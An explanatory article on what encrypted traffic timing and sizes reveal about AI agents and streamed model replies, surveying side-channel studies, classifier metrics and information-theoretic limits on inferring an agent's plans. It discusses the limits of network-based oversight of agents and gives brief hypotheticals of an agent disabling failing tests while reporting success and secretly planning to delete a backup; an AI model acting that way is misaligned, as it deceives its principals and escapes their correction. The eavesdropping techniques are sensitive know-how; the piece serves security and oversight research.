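# What timing and traffic patterns reveal about an AI agent's hidden plans

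## What an outside observer can see when an AI agent works

Traffic analysis is the practice of drawing conclusions from messages whose content the observer cannot read. The observer can still see when the messages travel, how large they are, which way they go and, usually, who sends and receives them. In the last few years researchers have applied it to AI agents, which here means language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and using the results to choose their next step. Encryption hides the content of nearly everything an agent sends over the internet, but it does little to hide the timing. A leak of this kind, through a system's behavior rather than the content of its messages, is called a side channel.

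The observer may be an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network or an employer who wants to know what the agents on the company's laptops are doing. Both start with the same kind of data, the agent's network traffic. To judge what they can learn from it, one has to know how an agent produces that traffic.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains in detail how it works. The user types a request. Codex adds its standing instructions, a list of available tools and a short description of the computer it is running on, then sends all of this, called the prompt, to a model on a remote server. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt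 and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Two features of this loop shape the traffic. The first is that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the uploads get longer until Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary. Then they start growing again.

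The second is streaming. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Most services send the text as it is produced, because users like to see the answer appear. Codex therefore receives a reply as a long series of small messages. The number of tokens in each message varies by service. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study of 28 commercial models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sent about one token per message and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55.

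### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Networks carry data in packets, small chunks that each bear a destination address. The content of an agent's packets usually travels under TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web pages. TLS stops anyone between the two ends from reading or altering the content. It makes no such promise about size. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, writes that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". McDonald and Bar Or put the relation in one line:

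$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. A message holding a long token is a few bytes bigger than a message holding a short one, before encryption and after it. Nothing in the cipher has broken. The standard does let applications add padding, meaningless bytes that blur the true length, but it leaves the decision to them, and Rescorla warns that robust protection will probably cost speed and bandwidth.

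An onlooker can usually tell at least roughly where the traffic is going. When a client opens a connection, it normally sends the server's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) specifies an extension that encrypts this name. The extension helps most when one company hosts many sites, because an onlooker then learns which company the client has contacted but not which site. The server's numerical address can still reveal the site if no other site shares it, and so can an unencrypted lookup of the name just before the connection.

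### Reading a trace

A trace is the recorded sequence of packets from one run or conversation. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write it as

$$F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of packet $i$ counted from the start, $s_i$ its size and $d_i$ its direction. A run of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction is a burst. Here is an invented trace of an agent that runs on a laptop, fetches a document and summarises it. Times are in seconds and sizes in bytes. To keep it short, each of the first five lines adds up a whole burst, and the last three show single packets.

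```
( 0.00,    40,000, out)
( 2.10,       700, in )
( 2.20,       500, out)
( 9.80, 1,800,000, in )
(10.90,   110,000, out)
(14.00,       190, in )
(14.04,       184, in )
(14.09,       197, in )   ... and so on until 31.00
```

The first line shows the agent uploading its prompt. The 700 bytes that come back are too few for an essay but enough for a tool call. The agent then sends a small request, waits more than seven seconds, and downloads 1.8 million bytes in about a second. The second upload is nearly three times the size of the first, as one would expect if the agent has added the document's text to its prompt. From the fourteenth second, small packets arrive at an even pace as the model streams its reply.

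All of this is easy to infer for someone who already knows what the agent was doing. The seven-second pause is the hardest part to interpret, because the trace would look the same whether the cause was a slow website, a busy server, a tool running on the laptop without using the network, or a user deciding whether to allow a command.

Real traces show such differences. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic between users and a range of commercial agents and published six examples. A web search produced two bursts, one for the retrieval and one for the summary. Traffic from a diagram-drawing agent began with a text description, followed by one call to an outside service, a long silence and a few small requests from the user's browser. Image generation produced text, then a pause, then one large transfer. Plain conversation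 without tools produced a nearly uniform flow. However, the six examples are hand-picked, and the researchers wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's core function, because a casual question to an email-writing agent produces traffic much like any chatbot's.

Their observer also watched from a different point in the network than the observer in the invented trace. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, it makes its tool calls from there too, so an observer near the user sees only the effects of those calls on the conversation.

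### Who is watching, and from where

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) sorts observers by position. In the basic case, all of them are passive, meaning they record traffic without altering or decrypting it. Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider, sees each message's two endpoints, time, length and direction. Pouryousef and colleagues remove the addresses and give their observer only time, size and direction, so their results measure how much the shape of the traffic reveals alone. A real eavesdropper usually has the addresses too, and an address may identify the company whose service is in use without any statistical analysis.

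Relays and cloud front ends, the companies that stand between a server and the public internet, see the same things in the traffic they forward. There are few of them. Dangol crawled the public registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found 1,424 distinct addresses that agents could reach. Cloudflare alone fronted 42% of them, the top three companies 75% and the top ten 92%. Dangol treats the figures as indicative because the registry changes fast and includes many experiments. A front end sees only the traffic to the servers behind it, and whether it can read the content depends on where the encryption ends. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues distinguish an arrangement in which the front end terminates the TLS connection and can read the content from one in which it passes the connection on without decrypting it.

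Agents built by different companies can find each other through registries that list what each agent does. A registry's operator sees little beyond the lookups, but a lookup for a "contract-review" agent reveals the task class, or kind of job, before any work begins.

The operator of a website that the agent visits can read the agent's requests and see when each one arrives, because the site is one end of the connection. The operator can't see what the agent does elsewhere unless several sites pool their records.

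*ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, is motivated by organisations that want to govern their staff's use of agents without inspecting what staff write. The obvious place to watch is the company's own network gateway. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists what an observer there will miss: which program on a laptop opened a connection, any laptop outside the office network, and any model that runs on the laptop itself. Aggregators add to the problem because they resell many companies' models through one address, so the address no longer identifies the model. A company can get round some of these limits by making its agents send their requests through a gateway that decrypts them, but it can then read the content too.

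Software on the agent's machine can fill most of these gaps. It can identify which program opened a connection, detect whether that program also runs commands, and read the agent's configuration files. With enough privileges it could also read the content, though Canale and Soulis's detector does not do so as a matter of policy.

The model provider has the fullest view. Bolin's account of the loop shows that every request carries the instructions, the tool list, the user's words, the earlier tool calls and their output. Customers can arrange for OpenAI not to store this material, but the server still has to process it. The provider can't see what a tool does on the user's machine beyond the output it returns. For observers without access to the content, the question is how much of it they can recover from the outside.

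### From traffic analysis to website fingerprinting

Traffic analysis is much older than the web. Packt's *Record padding*, a textbook section on TLS, calls it one of the oldest attacks on communication and says it reveals who talks to whom, how much, how often and when. Encryption on the web gave it a new use. Rescorla points out that inference is easiest when there are few possible messages to tell apart, citing a video service with a fixed catalogue in which each film has its own pattern of sizes. A survey of the field from the IRTF, the research body alongside the internet's main standards organisation, cites experiments of this kind on Netflix streams, and others that identified social media programs and encrypted lookups of site names.

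Website fingerprinting grew out of this and supplied most of the methods that researchers now use on agents. The IETF's *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020), the same survey, defines the observer as passive and local, meaning that it can tie traffic to a particular user. The observer visits a list of sites, records and labels the traces, trains a classifier on them, and then fingerprints a stranger's traffic by matching its trace against the collection. This worked even on Tor, a network built to conceal who visits what. Early versions relied on features that researchers chose by hand, such as packet counts and sizes, while later ones used neural networks that learn from the raw sequence. Good laboratory results have not always carried over to real traffic. The procedure is the same when the list contains models, agents or tasks instead of sites.

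### How to read the scores

Every study of this kind reports how often its classifier was right, but they measure this differently enough to mislead readers. In a hypothetical example, a detector looks for contract reviews among 10,000 agent runs, 100 of which are contract reviews.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Any other task | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

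The detector's accuracy, the share of all runs it classifies correctly, is 97.8%, which is lower than the 99% a detector would score if it never flagged anything.

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 out of 278, or 29%, so about seven in ten flags are wrong.

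The F1 score rolls precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.42. Balanced accuracy takes the recall of each category separately and averages them. With $C$ categories whose recalls are $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_C$, it comes to

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_C}{C}.$$

The detector in the table scores 89%, the average of 80% and 98%, and the detector that never flags anything drops to 50%. Macro-F1 similarly averages F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Zhang and colleagues report 94.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.924 for recognising what an agent is doing.

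An accuracy score needs to be compared with the chance level, the score that blind guessing would get. With ten equally common categories that is 10%, and with six it is about 17%. An overall score can also hide large differences between categories. When Pouryousef and colleagues sorted prompts into six categories using only the traffic from the replies, they got 67% right overall, but recall ranged from 53% for requests to write code to 80% for the easiest category.

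Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all cases. With the invented detector's recall still at 80% and its false positive rate at 2%, precision rises to 98% if half of all runs are contract reviews and falls to 0.4% if only one run in 10,000 is. Researchers tend to test on something close to the first mixture, while an eavesdropper looking for something rare faces the second.

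McDonald and Bar Or faced this problem with a classifier that looked for conversations on one sensitive topic. The classifier gives each trace a score, and the observer sets the threshold above which a trace is flagged. Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the trade-off. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and a random one scores about the base rate, which McDonald and Bar Or put at 50% for their data. Their best classifier reached 90.1% for GPT-4o as served by Microsoft. They then projected how the same classifier would perform on traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic. Even at a threshold strict enough to catch only 5% of the targets, the projected precision was 1.1%, or about one correct flag in ninety. They acknowledge that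 the projection is shaky, because they had fewer than 12,000 ordinary queries per model, too few to measure a very small false positive rate with confidence.

The classifier's training data matters as much as the formula. In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to a category from the training data, so the classifier only has to pick the best match. An open-world test also includes unfamiliar traces that the classifier should reject. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on 50 agents. The median F1 was above 0.85 in the closed world and stayed above 0.80 when they added agents that were not in the training data. That is a small drop, but the difficulty of an open-world test depends on which unfamiliar traces it includes, and the internet contains a great many.

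Pouryousef and colleagues tested only in a closed-world setting. Their prompt-sorting test was stricter, though, because it used only prompts absent from the training data, so the classifier could not score by recognising a question it had already seen. They also assumed that the observer can tell where one run ends and the next begins. On a laptop with several programs sending traffic at once, the observer would have to work that out first.

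## What it would mean to infer an agent's plan

An accuracy score means little unless the reader knows what the classifier had to get right. An observer who claims to have inferred an agent's plan may have named the model, recognised the kind of job, predicted the next web request or worked out the agent's goal. Suppose a company's agent reads a supplier's contract, looks up two court rulings and drafts a reply. An observer could try to infer five things about it.

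| Target | What the observer tries to name | In the example | What makes the answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model or agent behind the traffic | Codex, with a particular OpenAI model | The program that ran and the model that served its requests |
| Activity | The tool in use at a given moment | A web search | The tool call the agent made at that moment |
| Task class | The kind of job | Contract review | The job someone gave the agent, sorted into a category |
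| Next step | An action the agent has not yet taken | Downloading the second ruling | What the agent then does |
| Intention | The end that the steps serve | Getting the buyer a lower price | The end that actually guides the agent's choice of steps |

Identity is the easiest to check. Pouryousef and colleagues had their software record the model and the prompt category for every trace. Because the model affects how a reply streams and the kind of prompt affects how long it runs, they held the prompt fixed when testing for the model, and the model fixed when testing for the prompt category.

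Activity labels already involve some interpretation. *ANT* took the time of each step from the agents' session logs and used a language model to describe the step. It then sorted the 3,295 distinct descriptions into 47 groups. "WebSearch" just names a tool, but "SQL injection", an attack on a website's database, is a judgement about what a series of requests was doing. Task classes depend even more on who draws the boundaries. *ANT* separates general question answering from the assessment of scientific evidence, though both consist largely of looking things up, reasoning and answering.

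An observer trying to predict an agent's next step must often do so before the agent has chosen it, because the agent will choose after reading what the current tool call returns. Dangol's classifier recognises the task class early, from the opening of a workflow, but this helps predict the next step only to the extent that tasks in that class follow similar steps.

No log entry can establish what an agent intends. The prompt records what the user asked for, and any reasoning the model writes down may not match what drives its choices. A better test of whether an agent took a step to reach a certain goal is whether it would have acted differently if the step no longer served that goal. Finding out requires running the agent again under changed conditions, because a recording of one run doesn't show what the agent would have done otherwise.

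### Hidden from whom?

Encryption can hide an agent's plan from an eavesdropper, though the user may know the plan. A plan can also be hidden from the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, because the agent does not disclose it. For example, an agent told to fix a failing program might plan to switch off the failing tests and report success. Its principal could have every message in plain text and still not notice.

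Most published work concerns the eavesdropper. Pouryousef and colleagues review studies that inferred websites, conversation topics, the text of replies, and the identities of models and agents, and encryption was the obstacle in nearly all of them. *ANT* comes closer to the employer's problem because it includes malicious runs. But those runs are labelled malicious because of the task the experimenters gave the agent in its prompt, and the agent hid no aim from anyone.

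Methods that infer an agent's task from encrypted traffic may not work for inferring its undisclosed plans. An eavesdropper can run the same agent on known tasks and collect as many labelled traces as the budget allows, but nobody has a ready supply of traces labelled with undisclosed plans. Researchers could instruct an agent to conceal a plan, but its traffic might differ from that of an agent that conceals one unprompted.

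### When two plans leave the same traces

Suppose that plans $A$ and $B$ produce every possible trace $f$ equally often. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the observer has seen a trace:

$$\frac{P(A \mid f)}{P(B \mid f)} = \frac{P(f \mid A)}{P(f \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The fraction after the equals sign is 1 for every trace, so the odds don't change. No observer can tell the two plans apart from traces, regardless of the classifier's quality or the amount of training data. Dangol states the same limit as a type of game common in cryptography. The observer names two workflows, a referee picks one at random and runs it, and the observer guesses from the trace which one ran. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the observer's advantage is $|2p - 1|$. When the two workflows produce identical distributions of traces, the advantage is zero.

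The principle concerns distributions, and a single trace is a poor guide to a distribution. Network noise makes exact repeats rare even when an agent does the same thing twice. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) describes how this noise spoiled an earlier attempt to find the limits of website fingerprinting. The earlier method was based on an idealised observer who has a complete table of the traffic each page can produce and errs only when several pages share an entry. In noisy data, pages hardly ever share an entry, even if any real observer would confuse them, so the method makes defences look weaker than they are. Cherubin instead estimates the Bayes error, the smallest error any classifier could achieve from a given set of features. An observer who finds more informative features can still achieve a lower error.

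Suppose an agent writes a script that archives old invoices in some coding runs, and malware that destroys them in others. In a hard case, both kinds of run make the same calls, with the same message sizes and the same spread of delays. If the two kinds are equally common, the observer can identify which one a run is with at most 50% accuracy.

Different code consists of different tokens, so two real runs would produce different packet sizes on a service that streams one token per message. But the observer has to separate harmless scripts in general from malware in general, not tell two known texts apart. Both kinds of code can be long or short, in many programming languages, and written after any number of failed attempts. The observer's success therefore depends on how far the two sets of traces overlap.

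In *ANT*, malicious code generation looked much like normal coding, and several classifiers missed all of it. The malicious runs that resembled ordinary coding differed from it mainly in their repeated attempts to get past security barriers, their calls to the model and their changes of strategy. A classifier can use these signs, but they come from an agent meeting resistance. A classifier that relies on them might therefore miss malware that works on the first attempt, or flag a harmless agent stuck on a permission error.

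The agents' purposes are harder to tell apart if both write the same file-encryption script, one for an administrator who wants to protect the files and the other for a thief who wants to lock the owner out. Because the code is identical, someone who read every message would learn the purpose only if somebody had mentioned it. Decrypting the traffic would, by contrast, expose the invoice-destroying malware, because its code differs from the archiving script's.

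Traffic reveals differences in purpose when those purposes require different steps on the network. An agent summarising a company's website fetches a few pages. An agent looking for a way into the server behind the site scans it, probing many possible entry points to see which respond. In *ANT*, agents attacked a web shop built for security practice, and most of the classifiers that missed malicious coding caught nearly all of these runs. But detecting a scan doesn't establish its purpose, because a tester hired by the owner may send the same packets as an intruder, and nothing in them shows whether the owner agreed.

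### Plans that look slightly different

Most pairs of plans lie somewhere between identical and unmistakable. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, give the exact limit for two equally likely candidates:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all traces, of the absolute difference between a trace's probability under one plan and its probability under the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and it equals the best possible advantage in Dangol's game.

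In this invented example, the observer sees only whether a run contains a long silence. Plan $A$ produces one in 70% of runs and plan $B$ in 40%. The distance is $(0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3$. An observer who guesses $A$ after a silence and $B$ otherwise is right 65% of the time, and no other rule does better.

Repeated runs make small differences easier to detect. If the observer sees 15 independent runs of the same plan, the best accuracy in this example rises to about 89%. If the distributions are identical, accuracy stays at 50% even after a thousand runs. When an agent carries out its plan only once, the observer has a single trace to work from.

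The "inevitability" in Liu and colleagues' title has a precise meaning. They start with two activities that differ in the average of some traffic statistic, such as total bytes, by at least $\Delta$. Encryption, retransmission and network jitter may shift that average by up to $D$ for each activity, and the observer's equipment preserves at least a share $\rho$ of whatever difference is left. On a suitable scale, with $\Delta$ greater than $2D$, they show that

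$$\text{best accuracy} \geq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho(\Delta - 2D)}{4}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, $D = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the observer can reach at least 62%. To prevent this, the system would have to make the activities look alike from the start or distort its traffic more, which uses bandwidth or time. Liu and colleagues conclude that any efficient system with at least one such pair of activities must leak something. This is sound, but it doesn't mean that every plan leaks. The two coding runs have $\Delta = 0$ by stipulation, so the theorem does not apply to them.

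### Counting in bits

With more than two candidates it is convenient to measure uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely plans amount to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, since two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. Write $X$ for the plan, $Y$ for the trace, $H(X)$ for the uncertainty before the observer sees the trace and $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average uncertainty afterwards. The mutual information between plan and trace is the difference:

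$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For $M$ candidates and an error rate $P_e$, it states that

$$H(X \mid Y) \leq H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1),$$

where $H_2(q)$ stands for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $q$, which comes to $-[q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)]$ bits. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it in two steps. Someone who knows the observer's guess and wants the true plan can first ask whether the guess is right, which accounts for $H_2(P_e)$. If it is wrong, which happens in a share $P_e$ of cases, $M-1$ candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits.

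Now let a trace reveal 1 of the 2 bits. One bit remains, so $P_e$ has to satisfy

$$1 \leq H_2(P_e) + 1.585\,P_e.$$

At an error rate of 19% the right-hand side is $0.70 + 0.30$, or almost 1, and at lower error rates it is too small. The observer must therefore be wrong at least about 19% of the time, compared with 75% for blind guessing. Textbooks often use a simpler version, $P_e \geq 1 - (I + 1)/\log_2 M$, where $I$ is the mutual information. Here it gives a minimum of zero, which is true but useless. Scarlett and Cevher note that the simplification weakens the bound only slightly when there are many candidates.

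The 19% is the minimum error rate, and an observer with the same one bit may do much worse. To reach that minimum, every trace would have to leave one plan 81% likely and the other three equally likely. If half the traces identified the plan for certain and the other half revealed nothing, the error rate would be 37.5%. If every trace narrowed the four plans down to two equally likely ones, it would be 50%. An overseer might well prefer certainty about half the runs to an 81% guess about each of them, but can't tell from the number of bits alone which of these is possible.

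Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how far a classifier has narrowed down the possibilities. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Li, Guo and Hopper, 2017) calculates how many bits of information website traffic could be leaking at a given classifier accuracy. For 100 equally likely sites, where complete identification takes about 6.6 bits, the possible leakage at 95% accuracy spans only 0.33 bits. At 5% accuracy, the leakage could be anything from 0.06 to 6.36 bits. Low leakage guarantees low accuracy, but a classifier that usually names the wrong plan may still have ruled out most of the others.

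### Planning that sends nothing

Dangol claims that transport exposes coordination between agents and with tools, but does not extend this claim to an agent's internal planning. This is because only the prompt and the reply cross the network between agent and model in the agent loop. Planning inside the model sends no traffic of its own, so it can affect the trace only by changing a message or a delay.

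Scarlett and Cevher use the data processing inequality to bound what any estimate can achieve. Under this inequality, a guess that depends on the plan only through certain data cannot contain more information about the plan than the data do. A trace depends on the plan only through the agent's messages and delays, so no analysis of the trace can recover parts of the plan that don't affect them. For example, longer reasoning may delay a reply, and an observer can measure that delay, but its length reveals little about what the model was working out.

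A plan to act later is even harder to detect. Suppose an agent decides on Monday to delete a backup on Friday. In a loop like Codex's, a model carries over from one call to the next only what the prompt contains. The plan may survive as text, perhaps in a notes file that the agent rereads, which makes each upload that includes the note slightly larger. It may also survive without any text, if the model would make the same decision again on Friday. In that case, the agent's traffic before Friday may be indistinguishable from that of an agent with no such plan.

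## What the stream of a model's reply reveals about its content

Streaming exposes a model's reply through the size and timing of its messages. Size follows the lengths of the tokens inside, and timing varies with the text because many servers produce predictable text faster. Researchers have measured both effects mainly on chatbots. The effects should also appear in each reply within an agent's loop if the service streams it the same way, because an agent exchanges prompts and replies with its model over the same kind of connection.

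### Word lengths

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that when each packet carries one token of a model's reply, an eavesdropper can work out roughly how long each word is from the packet sizes. For the sentence "I have an itchy rash", the word lengths are 1, 4, 2, 5 and 4 letters.

Token lengths don't determine the words. If an eavesdropper knows only that the missing nouns in "She has a ... and a ..." have four and five letters respectively, English nouns can fill the gaps in nearly 800,000 ways, which leaves almost 20 bits of uncertainty. To narrow this down, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn lists of token lengths into English. The model used each sentence it predicted to help predict the next. Chatbots also repeat themselves, particularly in their opening lines, which made their replies easier to reconstruct.

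The observer in this study can be anywhere between the user and the service, for example on the same wireless network, and only records traffic. The researchers tried to reconstruct 10,000 GPT-4 replies to general questions. They scored each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares meaning more than wording, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. By this standard they inferred the topic of 55% of the replies. They reconstructed 29% closely, with a score above 0.9. The conference version of the paper reports about 53% and 27%.

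These percentages cover only the first segment of each reply, roughly its opening sentence. Over whole replies, the success rate was 38%, and only 5% scored above 0.9. The threshold of 0.5 is also generous. One reconstruction counted as a success changed a sentence about alcohol harming the liver into one about alcohol harming sleep, and another changed foods that help with mental focus into foods that help with weight loss. The eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol or diet, but would be wrong about the detail the user might most want to keep private.

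On live traffic, the results depended on how the service packaged its tokens. The success rate for opening segments was 53% for assistants in OpenAI's GPT marketplace, 38% for ChatGPT in a browser, and 18% for OpenAI's API (the interface other programs use to access its models), which sent tokens in pairs. Training data mattered even more. A model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies succeeded only 5% of the time. But an eavesdropper may not need replies from the service under attack, because models trained on GPT-4's replies also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, with a success rate of 41% at best and 30% when Copilot grouped some tokens together.

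### Generation speed

The timing of a reply can reveal more than its token count when some tokens take longer to generate than others. This happens on many servers because providers have adopted shortcuts such as speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Checking the draft takes the large model much less time than writing it. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and the process repeats from there. Text that the small model can predict therefore comes out faster.

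Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found signs of such shortcuts in GPT-4. They timed the first 100 tokens of replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 release took equally long on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo handled the easy requests 10% faster than the hard ones, and the official release in April 2024 handled them twice as fast. Carlini and Nasr couldn't tell which shortcuts OpenAI was using.

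The researchers then tested what an observer could learn by recording the traffic between a client and the provider. In the simplest test, the user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. A classifier told the two prompts apart 94.7% of the time with GPT-3.5. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, its accuracy was only 60% at first, but rose to 100% after the researchers corrected for packets that held several tokens.

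Few eavesdroppers know that their target will send one of two exact prompts. A more realistic test used ChatGPT's website and 40 questions about either medicine or programming. From a single reply, the classifier identified the topic 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. For short stories in one of ten languages, it identified the language just under half of the time. The classifier used packet sizes as well as delays in these website tests, so they don't show what timing reveals on its own.

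Timing fingerprints can also go out of date. Classifiers trained on the first day still worked on the Claude 3 models a month later. On GPT-4 Turbo they slowly got worse, and on GPT-3.5 their accuracy dropped to chance after about a month, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

Carlini and Nasr also recovered phone and credit card numbers from prompts. The attack worked on open-source systems, and the adversary had to add text to the user's requests, which a passive observer can't do.

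Speculative decoding can also leak information through packet sizes. If a server puts all the tokens from one round of drafting and checking into a single packet, a large packet means that most of the draft was right. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) measured this leak in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They assumed an observer at an internet provider or a compromised router, and a medical chatbot that receives one of 50 questions. A classifier trained on the same 50 questions identified the right one 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. These results were at a low temperature, which makes a model's replies vary little between runs. At a higher temperature, the range was 24% to 99.6%.

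In most of these systems, rewording the questions reduced the classifier's accuracy more than temperature did. The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase the test questions and tested a classifier trained only on other wordings. Its best results on the three systems they tried were 19%, 20% and 40%. These are still far above chance, but the drop suggests that much of the original accuracy came from recognising a particular text rather than a disease.

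Wei and colleagues also compared packet sizes with timing, using a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. They identified the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from the delays between packets. In a simulation of a busy server, accuracy from delays fell to 6.4%, while accuracy from sizes stayed the same. A survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), accordingly classes this leak as traffic analysis that may involve timing, rather than as a pure timing leak. The survey also overstates the method's accuracy on production deployments of vLLM, a widely used server program, as over 90%. The results above 90% came from research prototypes, and the best result on vLLM was 77.6%.

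### The length of the whole reply

An eavesdropper can learn something even from a service that doesn't stream. Because a model produces its tokens one after another, the time $T$ it takes to reply is roughly

$$T \approx n\tau,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\tau$ is the time per token. Reading the prompt takes some time too, but usually much less. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this relation to estimate token counts and then asked what the counts give away.

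An observer who knows the source language of a translation can infer the target language from how long the reply takes and the sizes of the encrypted request and reply. Models split some languages into many more tokens than others, so the same amount of text takes longer to produce in those languages. By pooling up to 50 translations from the same user, researchers identified the target language, out of 10 to 13, with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three translation models.

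Their other case was a model that classifies texts and explains each decision. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative may tend to write longer explanations for one label than the other. Worked examples in the prompt can reinforce this tendency. With such examples, the token count revealed GPT-4o's label 86.9% of the time. Timing GPT-4o's replies over the internet, without access to the exact count, revealed it 74.7% of the time.

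In both cases the observer had to know what task the model was doing. For example, a reply of about 200 tokens hints at the model's verdict only if the observer knows that the model is choosing between two verdicts and that it usually uses about 200 tokens for one and 120 for the other.

### Spotting one topic

Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or's study of 28 commercial models, tests whether an observer can pick out conversations on one topic chosen in advance. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version to each model 100 times and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. Each conversation was one question and one reply. The researchers recorded the traffic on the machines that sent the questions and trained classifiers on the message sizes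 and the gaps between messages. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of the training data, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings they had not been trained on.

For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier had an AUPRC of 98% or more, where a random one would score about 50%. The paper's text gives the number of models as 17, but its table shows 17 only if the threshold is lowered to 97%. The best classifiers scored between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models, and 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models. Gemini sends many tokens per message, which obscures their individual lengths. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because Nova Pro sent about one token per message and the best classifier still scored only 78% on it.

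Sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the best score from sizes alone was 100%, and from timing alone 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 83% from timing and 79% from sizes. Results also varied with the company running the model. The score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6% when OpenAI served it and 93.4% when Microsoft did.

With 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering, the projected precision for GPT-4o was 1.1%. At the same ratio, McDonald and Bar Or report a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models.

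The small sample of ordinary questions is as much of a problem here. At this ratio, with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R + 10{,}000\,F}.$$

To reach even 99% precision at 20% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in five million ordinary conversations. Judging by the paper's table, each test seems to have included only about 2,300 ordinary questions. Four models drop from 100% precision at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for a single false positive among 2,343 questions, which is a fifth of the Quora set. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 2,343 questions, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true false positive rate as high as about one in 780, which would make its precision 1.5%. A projected precision of 100% therefore means only that no ordinary question in a small sample looked as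 suspicious as the most recognisable fifth of the target questions.

McDonald and Bar Or argue that a real adversary might do better than they did. Their classifiers kept improving as they trained on more of a larger GPT-4o dataset, which had 121,111 conversations. An observer could also watch the same user for weeks or use longer conversations. But scores could also be lower in practice, because randomly chosen Quora questions are easy to tell apart from questions about money laundering. Replies about the legality of tax evasion or insider trading would probably look much more similar, and McDonald and Bar Or didn't test the classifier on those. Several providers have also introduced countermeasures since the study.

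### Reading a conversation

A detector like Whisper Leak's predicts only whether a conversation is about a particular subject. That may be enough for a government that wants a list of people who ask about a banned subject. But the detector doesn't recover what the user asked or what the model replied, and it shows nothing about unflagged conversations except that they are probably about something else. Recovering the text of a conversation requires choosing among an enormous number of possible texts.

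NetEcho, a system that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *NETECHO*, tries to reconstruct both the prompt and the reply from traffic. It compares the victim's traffic with a collection of the observer's own conversations with the same service. Language models then write a new prompt and reply on the same subject, using the traffic to constrain the wording. The researchers point out that different conversations can produce identical traffic, so even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the reconstruction is right.

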